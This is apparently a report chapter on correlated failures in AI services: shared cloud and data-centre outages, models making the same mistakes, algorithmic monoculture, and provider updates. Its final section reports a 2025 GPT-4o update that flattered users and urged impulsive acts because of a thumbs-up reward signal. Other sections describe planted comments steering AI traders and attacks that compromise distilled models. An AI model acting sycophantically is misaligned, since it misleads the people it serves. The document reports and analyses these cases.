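Vendors have similar incentives. Raghavan and Schneier argue in *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* (2024) that companies gave up resilience for short-term profit. A vendor earns more by becoming essential to its customers and running with few spare resources, while its customers save money by not paying for backups. The Foundation for American Innovation replied that the market had punished CrowdStrike quickly, since its shares lost a quarter of their value and Delta sought damages. This gives CrowdStrike a strong incentive to avoid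 another outage, but a falling share price does not compensate passengers or patients, and contracts often limit what even direct customers can recover.

Some of the effects on outsiders are beneficial. CrowdStrike uses what it learns from attacks on one customer to protect the others, so each new customer can make the product slightly better for the rest. Heavy reliance on one vendor is therefore a mistake for society only when the extra harm from simultaneous failures exceeds these benefits plus any reliability the shared vendor adds.

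A single firm can do little about this. If one of the hundred leaves the shared vendor for an equally reliable alternative, it pays the whole cost of switching, but expected harm falls only from 100 to 98. Geer and colleagues had this kind of problem in mind when they asked governments to set the limit, because customers had little reason to set it themselves.

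## AI services that fail together through shared infrastructure

Buying access to a second AI provider may protect a company less than it expects, because AI providers rent much of the equipment they run on, and two of them can rent from the same supplier.

### From the user to the chips

A question to ChatGPT or Claude passes through equipment owned by several companies. It may first reach a web network such as Cloudflare's, which filters out attacks. Ordinary software, often on a cloud company's servers, then checks the user's login and retrieves the conversation so far. The model runs on specialised chips, possibly in a different data centre with a different owner. The AI provider supplies the model and the software that assigns each request to a chip. A fault in any of these layers can prevent an answer, and the user may see a similar error message whichever one has failed.

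Many large organisations now rely on the leading AI providers, judging by what they pay. PitchBook's investor report *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) says that Anthropic had more than 1,000 customers that each spent over $1 million a year. The State of AI, a news site, reports that Anthropic has said its customers include eight of the ten largest American companies by revenue. A survey of 260,000 Americans, cited in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026), found that 6% paid for ChatGPT. Spending is only a rough guide to dependence, since a company can pay a million dollars for a tool and still manage without it for an afternoon.

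The providers in turn rely on a small group of suppliers. In October 2026, Anthropic described its suppliers in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that its three main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic runs its models on chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and it spent years building software to assign work among them. It is therefore probably less exposed to any one supplier than many of its customers are to Anthropic. But its three cloud suppliers also compete with it, invest in it and buy its models, and Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs".

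Anthropic also rents computing capacity from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which owns SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), the maker of the chatbot Grok. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what the two companies have disclosed. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with over 220,000 Nvidia chips. By June the deal covered about 325,000 chips across Colossus 1 and a newer site, Colossus 2. After further deals, Anthropic expected to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month from December. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, more than the $5.6 billion that all of Anthropic's computing cost in the second quarter of 2026.

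SpaceX depends on Anthropic too, if Bloomberg is right that Anthropic is the unnamed customer that accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. These sums don't show which models would stop working if a particular data centre failed, and outsiders usually learn that only when one fails.

### The file that stopped Cloudflare

On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare made many websites and apps unreachable. The companies affected included OpenAI, Anthropic and the social network X, according to *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) by ThousandEyes, Cisco's network-monitoring business. ThousandEyes found that connections to Cloudflare were working but Cloudflare's servers were answering requests with errors. OpenAI's models may have been running normally all morning, but people who went through Cloudflare could not reach them.

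The fault began in Cloudflare's service for detecting bots. A machine-learning model scores how likely each request to a customer's website is to come from a program instead of a person. The model needs a file that lists the features, or traits of a request, that it should consider. Cloudflare generates this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network, because the people who run bots keep changing their methods. CrowdStrike sent out detection files several times a day for a similar reason.

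Cloudflare (2025) traced the error to a change in the permissions of the database that produces the file. One query requested a list of columns without specifying which part of the database to search. Before 11:05 UTC that day, the query had access to only one part, so the omission made no difference. After the change, it also had access to a second part with the same columns, so the list included duplicates. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but its figures imply a larger increase, from about 60 features to more than 200.

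Cloudflare's traffic software had reserved memory for 200 features. It checked the file against that limit, a kind of check that CrowdStrike's sensor lacked in 2024. But Cloudflare's programmers had not written code to handle a file that was too long, so the software stopped. Such a check prevents a crash only if the program can then carry on, for example by keeping the previous file.

In other ways the two failures were very similar. In each, an automatic system sent a data file everywhere within minutes, and the file exposed an assumption that programmers had made long before. Both companies had trusted the file because it came from their own systems. Cloudflare promised afterwards to check such files as strictly as customer input, and has since built a system for releasing them in stages.

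Cloudflare took longer than CrowdStrike to find the cause, partly because it was making the database change gradually. Only some of the database's servers had the new permissions at first, so every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one. Websites recovered and then failed again, so Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack. Their suspicion grew when the company's status page, which is hosted outside its own network, also went down, though this turned out to be a coincidence. The engineers stopped the bad files at 14:24 and had most traffic flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors. The remaining services were back by 17:06.

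Customers on an older version of the traffic software saw no errors, but the software gave every visitor a score of zero, so any customer who had asked Cloudflare to block bots would have turned away many real people.

Some customers bypassed Cloudflare before it had repaired the fault. They changed their internet address records to send visitors straight to their own servers, which made their sites reachable but gave up Cloudflare's protection. ThousandEyes saw the first of these changes at about 11:48, when Cloudflare acknowledged the problem. X switched at around 13:40 and stayed up, although the delay measured from Tokyo rose from 1.2 milliseconds to 112. Customers who needed Cloudflare's control panel had more trouble, because its login page relied on another Cloudflare product that the same fault had stopped. The CrowdStrike outage had similarly cut customers off from their own recovery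 keys.

### Counting the disruptions

Two large cloud services had failed in the month before. On 20 October 2025, Amazon's AWS had a fault in DynamoDB, a database service that many other programs use. On 29 October, Microsoft's Azure had a fault in Front Door, which directs web traffic. Ookla, which runs the outage-reporting site Downdetector, cites both as cloud failures that quickly affected people using AI.

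Ookla's study, summarised in Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), is the broadest count of AI disruptions so far. It covers 3.72 million reports that Americans filed between January 2025 and mid-April 2026 about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, AWS and Azure. Ookla counted a disruption day whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. The four AI services had 6 disruption days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the fourth quarter and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

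Claude accounts for most of the rise, with 39 of the 51 disruption days. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT had only 12 between them. But Ookla's definition exaggerates Claude's share. Hardly anyone reported problems with Claude before mid-July 2025, which lowered its median for the whole period. Once far more people were using it, a fairly ordinary bad day could exceed ten times that median. ChatGPT had a large audience throughout, so its threshold was high. It had just two disruption days in early 2026, even though it had drawn about 68,000 reports on a single day the previous December.

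User reports therefore reflect faults, popularity and willingness to complain. Users also report the service they were trying to use, which may not be where the fault was. During the Cloudflare outage, someone who could not open ChatGPT could reasonably have reported a problem with ChatGPT, even though the fault was at Cloudflare.

Some of the increase for Claude was still real. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) reported in April that surging demand was straining Anthropic's computing capacity and that users were facing tighter limits and periodic outages. Renting Colossus 1 the next month gave Anthropic more capacity, but also exposed Claude to faults in a competitor's data centre.

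### The morning of 3 September 2026

Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed for some users on 3 September 2026. Walker (2026) wrote that day in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common, but it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. The times below come from the companies' statements and status pages.

| Service | Errors began (UTC) | Errors ended (UTC) | Company's explanation |
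|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:07 | An outage at the Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI's coding tool) | 14:43 | First fix at 15:17; incident closed at 16:55 | A routing error |

Anthropic reported that it had found the cause within about 15 minutes of its first public notice, but the repair took much longer. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6939* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's updates, shows that the failure affected at least five Claude models. By 15:25 only two of them, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, still had more errors than usual. The failure also affected the Claude website, the coding tool Claude Code and the API that other companies' software uses to call the models.

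SpaceXAI apologised in one message to Grok's users and to its "impacted compute partners", whom it did not name. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that Musk promised corrective action, but that the company did not disclose what had gone wrong in Memphis.

At OpenAI, the routing error made ChatGPT and Codex unavailable to some users for 34 minutes. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI's status page later recorded a second period of errors. All three services therefore failed at the same time for at least 34 minutes, and for up to an hour and a half if OpenAI's errors never fully stopped in between.

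Users also reported problems with Google's Gemini, and some news outlets counted it as a fourth failure. Google had not acknowledged a fault, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found none listed for that day in the incident history of Google's cloud service. Some people may have reported problems with Gemini because they had read that the other chatbots were down.

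### Did Claude and Grok share a fault?

Given the known facts, a shared fault in Memphis is the most likely explanation for the errors in Claude and Grok. The errors began about seven minutes apart, and Anthropic was renting a very large number of chips from SpaceX. Claude's errors appear to have started slightly earlier, but the recorded times depend on how quickly each company noticed its errors. A gap of a few minutes is therefore weak evidence of which service failed first, and it doesn't rule out a fault that began with Grok.

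Chance alone would rarely produce such close timing. Pulsetic recorded Claude incidents of roughly three hours each on 8 July, 29 July and 24 August. That is about one every 19 days. At that rate, the chance that Claude would fail within ten minutes of any given Grok outage is about one in 1,400. Even if Claude had failed every other day, the chance would be below 1%. These odds somewhat understate the likelihood of a coincidence, because two other providers failing together would have seemed just as striking. Cloudflare's status page also shows that unrelated systems sometimes break at the same moment.

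However, Anthropic named no outside supplier when WIRED asked about the outage. The "compute partners" may also have been other companies, since the startup Reflection rents chips at Colossus 2 too, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026).

Anthropic had rented all of Colossus 1, so Grok was presumably running somewhere else. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that Musk said, when the deal was announced, that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that SpaceX had struggled to connect Colossus 1 with two other campuses more than ten miles away. A fault confined to Colossus 1 should therefore have stopped Claude but not Grok. A single fault that stopped both would have had to be at Colossus 2, where both companies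 had chips, or in something the sites share.

Most of the affected Claude models recovered more than an hour and a half before Grok did. Anthropic could have moved their work from Memphis to chips at Amazon or Google, but the earlier recovery is equally consistent with a fault in Anthropic's own systems. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* found that none of the companies had linked its outage to another's. The Memphis outage and its effect on some partners are confirmed, and it is reasonable to infer that Anthropic was one of them.

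### Why ChatGPT failed later

The same explanation does not work for ChatGPT, which failed about 80 minutes after Claude. OpenAI gave a specific cause of its own and mentioned no supplier. Cloudflare, AWS and Azure, the companies most likely to have affected all three services, had reported no major incidents when the news site Ars Technica checked that day.

ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports that some X users suggested a domino effect. With Claude and Grok down, so many people may have turned to ChatGPT that it failed too. This would be a cascade in the sense used earlier, but an unusual one, because ChatGPT would have failed without depending on either of the others.

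Grok's users could hardly have caused it. The survey of 260,000 Americans found that only 0.174% paid for Grok, so if all of them had moved to ChatGPT, its number of paying users would have grown by about 3%. Claude's users are a more plausible cause. A programmer whose coding agent stops working can open Codex within minutes, and an agent working through a long task uses far more computing power than a person asking questions. The delay could also fit this explanation, since 14:43 UTC was mid-morning in New York and the start of the workday in California.

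But OpenAI blamed a routing error, which can happen without a surge of new users. OpenAI explained in a write-up of another outage that an update had made its routing incompatible with an internal service already in use. That service could no longer retrieve users' data, and logins failed across ChatGPT, Codex and the API that other companies' software uses. Engineers coping with a surge might conceivably make such a mistake, so both explanations could be true. Without published figures showing a surge, though, an unrelated mistake at OpenAI is the simpler explanation.

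Coincidence is also more plausible here than for Claude and Grok, because ChatGPT's errors only had to begin during a disruption of more than three and a half hours, rather than within a few minutes of another failure. OpenAI has partial failures like this from time to time. One on the evening of 2 June lasted over two hours and caused login problems in ChatGPT and rejected requests in Codex (OpenAI, 2026).

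A company that used Claude and kept ChatGPT in reserve may have lost both for half an hour or more that morning, even if the two failed for separate reasons. A company that kept Grok in reserve instead had nearly three hours of overlapping problems. If the Memphis explanation is right, that company had paid for two providers but relied partly on one supplier's data centres for both.

### Recovery without repairs

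Unlike the CrowdStrike crash, an outage at a remote service leaves customers' computers working. Once Cloudflare replaced its file and restarted its software, websites came back without their owners fixing anything. The closest thing to a customer repair after 3 September was pairing phones with Codex again, which OpenAI said some people who controlled it from their phones might need to do.

Recovery can still be uneven. When Cloudflare restored its service in November 2025, so many customers tried to log in to the control panel at once that it slowed down again for most of an hour. Interrupted work may also be lost. A chatbot user can ask again, but a coding agent that stops partway through a long task may leave files half-changed, and somebody has to work out what it had finished.

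Customers of a remote service have less control over how long an outage lasts than customers who run software on their own machines. Companies hit by the CrowdStrike crash could speed up repairs by adding technicians, but when Claude went down, Anthropic's customers could only wait or use something else.

Outages at AI providers are also much more frequent. The four Claude incidents between 8 July and 3 September lasted about 12 hours in total, or just under 1% of that period, although many requests may have succeeded during those hours. A three-hour interruption should do far less harm than the days or weeks that some victims of NotPetya and the CrowdStrike crash lost, except where work cannot wait, as in a hospital or on a customer-service line that no longer has enough staff to answer the phones.

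These outages were short because the providers still had working equipment and undamaged data. The Change Healthcare attack disrupted hospitals' work for more than two weeks, even though it left their own computers intact. An attacker who destroyed an AI provider's systems, as NotPetya destroyed Maersk's, could leave the provider's customers without service for at least that long.

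## AI models that make the same mistakes

AI models can fail many people at once even while every service is running. During the outages of 3 September 2026, users saw error messages and knew something was wrong. But if thousands of small firms asked a chatbot whether a new tax rule applied to them and it wrongly told them it didn't, they would see no error message or incident report. An owner who checked with another company's model might get the same wrong answer and take the agreement as confirmation.

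AI models have correlated errors when they get the same questions wrong more often than chance would produce. Neither NotPetya nor the CrowdStrike crash had a close equivalent to this problem, because their victims could see that their computers had stopped, while a wrong answer can go unnoticed. Switching to another provider helps only if its model is right where the first was wrong.

### Telling shared mistakes from chance

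Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so they will agree at least that often. To find out whether they share mistakes, researchers have to compare their wrong answers and allow for matches that happen by chance. The table shows hypothetical answers from two models to eight questions with four options each.

| Question | Correct answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Result |
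|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | Both right |
| 2 | C | C | C | Both right |
| 3 | D | D | D | Both right |
| 4 | B | B | A | Only Model 1 right |
| 5 | A | D | A | Only Model 2 right |
| 6 | C | A | A | Both wrong, same answer |
| 7 | B | D | D | Both wrong, same answer |
| 8 | D | C | B | Both wrong, different answers |

Both models were wrong on three questions and gave the same wrong answer on two of them, an agreement rate of 67%. Each question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree only 33% of the time. Three questions are far too few to draw conclusions from, so the real studies use thousands.

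*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that counts all the questions. The two models in the table gave the same answer to five of the eight, or 0.625. Each was right half the time, so unrelated models of the same accuracy would both be right on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the questions and give the same wrong answer on another 0.5 × 0.5 × ⅓ = 0.083, for a total of 0.333. The score is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.625 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.44. Unrelated models would score about zero, and models that always agreed would score 1. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so a model nearly undecided between two answers counts as partly agreeing with both.

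Both calculations assume that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true, so agreement above chance doesn't prove that two models share a component or that one company copied the other. The reason for the agreement matters little to someone relying on the second model to catch the first one's mistakes.

### How often two wrong models agree

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of shared mistakes, used published answers from two leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests. On the leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, 349 models answered 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% by chance. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, and the figure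 was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. Almost every pair of models agreed more often than chance would predict.

A Google model and a model from a company called Writer were both wrong on about 22% of Helm's questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models, but agreement that close is hard to explain without one. A customer who bought both for variety could not have told from the companies' names that the models made nearly all the same mistakes on these questions.

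More accurate models agreed more often when wrong. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 percentage points more often than two average ones, while sharing a developer added only 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, higher accuracy added about 5 points, compared with 7 for a shared developer and 8 for a shared base architecture. Choosing models from different companies therefore probably reduces shared mistakes somewhat, but how much depends on the models and questions.

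Some of these shared mistakes may come from errors in the official answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models it examined got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. If the models had picked at random among the nine wrong options, the most popular one would have attracted about 23% of them. The actual share was spread evenly between 23% and 100%, and on some questions all 37 chose the same wrong answer. Errors in the official answers could explain some of this unanimity. They would exaggerate the agreement between models, especially for the best ones, which make few real mistakes.

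### Whether better models err more alike

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard and found that more capable models had higher similarity scores on both question sets tested. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in the same group, which reduced the influence of companies that build one model from another. The score adjusts for accuracy, so better models do not score higher merely because they agree on right answers.

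The cause of the trend is not settled. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of it. The trend was stronger among models trained further to follow instructions, and different internal designs did not seem to be enough to make models diverse. Overlapping training data is an obvious candidate, since most developers draw on the public internet.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows mathematically why shared data can matter so much. Some of a model's mistakes come from random choices made during training, and training it again on the same data may produce a version without them. Other mistakes come from gaps in the data, which training more models on the same data doesn't fill. If a small group of well-qualified job applicants never appears in the data, every model trained on it may reject them, even if the models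 are accurate overall.

Evidence from programming complicates the trend. Nogueira and colleagues, whose test of AI-written programs came up earlier, found that the stronger of their 12 models had more distinctive failures than the weaker ones. They read roughly 650 faulty programs and found that the weaker models often made the same simple mistakes, which the stronger models avoided. On one problem, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that failed by running out of time.

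The two findings conflict less than they first appear to, because Goel and colleagues compared strong models with other strong models, while Nogueira and colleagues mostly compared strong models with weaker ones. When Nogueira and colleagues combined programs from two strong models, the benefit was only moderate. Both studies used models that newer ones have since surpassed, so neither shows whether the most capable models of late 2026 are more alike or less.

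### What a second opinion is worth

A company might use one model to write software and another to check it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives a formula for how often a flaw gets past both. The formula multiplies the average rate at which the first model makes the flaw by the average rate at which the second misses it, then adds the covariance of the two rates. The covariance is positive when both models do badly on the same tasks.

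Suppose one AI model makes a mistake on 10% of tasks, and a second model that checks its work misses 10% of mistakes. If their failures are independent, 1% of tasks end with an uncaught mistake. Now suppose one task in ten is hard for both models. On hard tasks, the first model errs 55% of the time and the second misses 55% of mistakes. On the rest, both rates are 5%, so each model still averages 10% across all tasks. The share of tasks with an uncaught mistake is now 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05², or about 3.3%, which is more than three times as high even though the checker is as good on average as before.

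Ghanem points out that safety standards judge a checker's independence by its organisation, so two companies with separate staff, managers and budgets can satisfy such a standard while licensing the same model. He recommends measuring whether a checker misses the builder's mistakes more often than other people's. He expects models that build, defend and attack software to fail together, but calls this a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested across all three roles.

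Voting among the programs that Nogueira and colleagues tested raised average reliability only from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for five. That was 44% of the improvement that voting would have produced if the programs had failed independently. With three programs, the share was 43%. When all the programs came from one model, the shares fell to 24% for five programs and 27% for three. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference.

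The best pairing of models achieved 59% of the possible improvement with three programs and 69% with five, so choosing models carefully can help considerably. But a company with access to the most reliable single model, which scored 0.98, would have done slightly better using it alone than using any of the combinations. Testing can also make programs look more different than they are. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed the tests in 16 different ways, yet most had the same underlying mistake.

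In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to choose better combinations of models in advance, using 38 newer models from 20 providers. They collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed pairs of answers with software that shortens text by finding patterns in it. Two texts with similar patterns shrink more when compressed together. After correcting for length and for the characters used, they could measure how differently two models write without knowing how either works.

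Models whose writing differed more tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, though the relationship was modest. Tieman and Markou then had groups of five models vote on answers. The most diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of equally capable models. They think the gain was small partly because the available models differed so little, even across 20 providers.

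Shared mistakes also distort the tests that buyers use to compare models. Developers often have one model grade another's answers, since human graders are slow and expensive. Goel and colleagues found that all nine judge models they tested gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from one of Meta's Llama models. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%, so a buyer who relied on that judge would have picked the worse model.

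### Simulated traders

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studied decisions instead of test answers. The researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price movements and analysts' opinions. A sensible trader buys when the price is below the true value, so agreement on that is harmless. The researchers therefore subtracted the part of each model's trades that this gap explained and compared what was left.

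The leftover behaviour was more alike in pairs of more capable models, whether the researchers measured capability with a knowledge test or with users' ratings. Sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference. The capability result supports the trend that Goel and colleagues found, but seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them. That is too little data to conclude that sharing a provider doesn't matter, especially since Kim and colleagues found that it did.

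Ross and colleagues also calculated how far averaging across models could reduce these leftover movements. If N models each have variance σ² and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their average is (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ². Only the first term shrinks as N grows. In their measurements, a single model's variance was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so averaging across more models like these could remove at most about half of the variance.

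In a second experiment, AI traders joined a simulated market with traders who bought and sold at random. The more AI traders there were, the more closely the price followed the asset's true value. Then the researchers gave every AI trader the same eight comments each round, all claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. This reversed the effect. As the share of AI traders rose, the price moved further from the true value, until the average error was five to seven times the baseline. One model traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, less often than if it had chosen at random.

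The result shows that an advantage shared by all the traders can quickly become a weakness, but the conditions were extreme. Each market contained copies of only one AI model, so the experiment doesn't show that models from different companies would be misled together. The comments also included instructions to use the lower value, and the only evidence against them was the price signal they disputed. The random traders could not be misled because they ignored all information. Human traders who read the same comments might have done badly too.

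### Forecasts and the people who read them

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to estimate the probability of a yes on 568 already resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Between pairs of models, the errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed this. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes.

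If the three models' errors were of similar size, averaging their forecasts would have reduced the variance of the error by only about 15%. Spiro concludes that the models act as a single oracle with some noise, citing earlier research that puts the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. That conclusion is too strong, because the correlation between errors counts any surprise as a shared error. Two people who independently gave every event a chance of about 50% would be wrong by about the same amount in the same direction each time, so their errors would be almost perfectly correlated. The human figures also come from other studies, so the comparison may not be fair.

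Spiro also looked for signs that people had adopted the models' errors. For 179 questions, the site had forecasts from before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and from February 2023 onwards. Between the two periods, human forecasts moved towards both the models' answers and the truth. Once Spiro allowed for the shift towards the truth, the remaining shift towards the models' answers was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

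This is weak evidence that people are immune. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured, and its later forecasts were made soon after ChatGPT appeared. Metaculus also attracts skilled forecasters, who had little reason to defer to the best model because their combined predictions had about half its squared error.

Even before ChatGPT, people tended to be too optimistic or too pessimistic about the same topics as the models. This suggests that the models may have learned these habits from human writing, rather than people learning them from the models. But the comparison covers only five topics, so the pattern could easily be chance.

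### Weaknesses inherited through distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It is a cheap way to pass on abilities, but it can also pass on weaknesses. The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. A customer who uses both a distilled Qwen and a distilled Llama may think the two are unrelated, although both were trained on R1's outputs.

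Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose a measure of shared weakness called systemic adversarial robustness. The score is the smallest number of distinct attacks that would together compromise a given share of a pool of models, divided by the size of the pool. A low score means that the models share weaknesses. For example, if the pool has 20 models and the target is 85%, or 17 models, a single attack that works on all 17 gives a score of 1/20, or 0.05. If each model needs its own attack, the score is 17/20, or 0.85.

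The researchers first tried the measure on small models that recognise handwritten digits. A pool of models with different designs and training scored higher than a pool of near-copies. The researchers then trained 20 of the varied models on digits labelled by a common teacher. After that, it took substantially fewer attacks to compromise 85% of the pool. Each model on its own was about as easy to attack as before, so a company that tested its models one at a time would have missed the change.

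The same pattern appeared in language models. Pools distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and pools that independent developers had trained on outputs attributed to Claude Opus, had lower estimated scores than the models they were built from. These scores are upper limits, because the search for attacks may miss a smaller set that would work. The method also assumes the attacker has full access to the models, which outsiders have for openly published models but not for those that providers keep on their own servers. The experiments are good evidence that distillation can concentrate weaknesses, but they don't show how vulnerable the main commercial services are.

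### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers use the same algorithm. The economic argument against it rests on a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that firms can all be worse off sharing an algorithm even when it is the best one for each firm alone. Cohen and colleagues explain that separate evaluators are less likely to make the same errors, so several noisy evaluators can serve society better than one shared rule.

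A small example shows how this can happen. Two firms, choosing in random order, each hire one of three applicants, two good and one bad. Each firm's recruiter ranks the bad applicant first 20% of the time, second 40% and last 40%. An algorithm is more accurate, ranking the bad applicant first 10% of the time, second 44% and last 46%. The table shows each firm's chance of hiring the bad applicant.

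| What the firms use | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 26% | 26% |
| Firm 1 uses the algorithm, Firm 2 its recruiter | 17.8% | 28% |
| Both use the algorithm | 27% | 27% |

Firm 1 gains a lot by switching to the algorithm. Firm 2 then gains a little by switching too, from 28% to 27%. But both end up worse off than when they started, and neither can improve by switching back alone. If the shared algorithm ranks the bad applicant second, the firm that chooses second always hires him, whereas with a separate ranking it might have spotted the better one.

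The loss in this example is only one percentage point, and a much better algorithm would leave both firms better off. The 2021 result shows that the trap is possible, but real employers may not be in it.

Kim and colleagues tested the idea with real CVs and 20 language models, using people's ratings to judge how well applicants suited the jobs. When firms used AI, they hired the least suitable applicants if they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best when each used the newest model from a different company. The mistakes of these newest models were more alike than those of randomly selected models, but the newest models were also more accurate, which mattered more here.

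### The case for tolerating monoculture

Critics of monoculture worry most about people whom every employer rejects, and another simulation by Kim and colleagues seems to support them. Twenty firms with the same vacancy each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each firm ranked applicants using a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants received no interview anywhere, compared with fewer than 1% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of those rejected were presumably unsuitable for the job, so the 20% figure overstates the harm.

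Hedden and Raghavan argue that this objection fails, although Raghavan helped prove the 2021 result. They argue that an interview has little value to someone who doesn't get the job, and that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how firms rank applicants. Even when firms share an algorithm, rejection by one doesn't mean rejection by all, because the next firm can hire whoever came second. In a version of Kim and colleagues' simulation with a fixed number of jobs, applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better when all the firms used one model. The best-ranked applicants received several offers and could choose among them.

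A related worry is that a single biased algorithm could shut out a whole ethnic group, whereas ninety different algorithms are unlikely to share one bias. Hedden and Raghavan reply that people can also lose out when firms use different algorithms, even if every algorithm ranks them fairly well. Someone whom every firm ranks second may never be hired if each firm has a different first choice. Which system is more likely to exclude a group depends on the biases one assumes the algorithms have. They add that bias may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in ninety.

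Hedden and Raghavan are also unpersuaded by objections about people's control over their prospects. A shared algorithm may leave applicants fewer ways to improve their chances by honest effort, and it may also be easier to game. They find that some considerations of this kind count against a shared algorithm and others count in its favor.

They do accept the objection that many algorithms together can draw on more information than any one of equal quality, and are more likely to select unfamiliar kinds of candidates. They answer that a single system could combine all the algorithms and keep these benefits, though they doubt whether that is practical.

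Their reply on exclusion works best where the number of places is fixed, as in hiring, but the number of tumours that doctors can find on scans is not fixed. A second reader will catch some that the first one missed only if the two make different mistakes. The proposal to combine algorithms also works only if the algorithms make different mistakes, and in the experiments with voting, even models from different companies often made the same ones.

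## AI models and tools that are changed, withdrawn or hijacked

A model's mistakes can also change from one day to the next, because the provider decides which version its customers use. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of its GPT-4o model in about a year. A company that tested the model before one of these updates could have had a noticeably different model afterwards.

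### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, so the new signal probably rewarded flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that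 had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update gave good results, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response.

In 2024, CrowdStrike released data files without first trying them on a small group. OpenAI did try its product on a small group, but the trial did not help because the fault made people like the product more.

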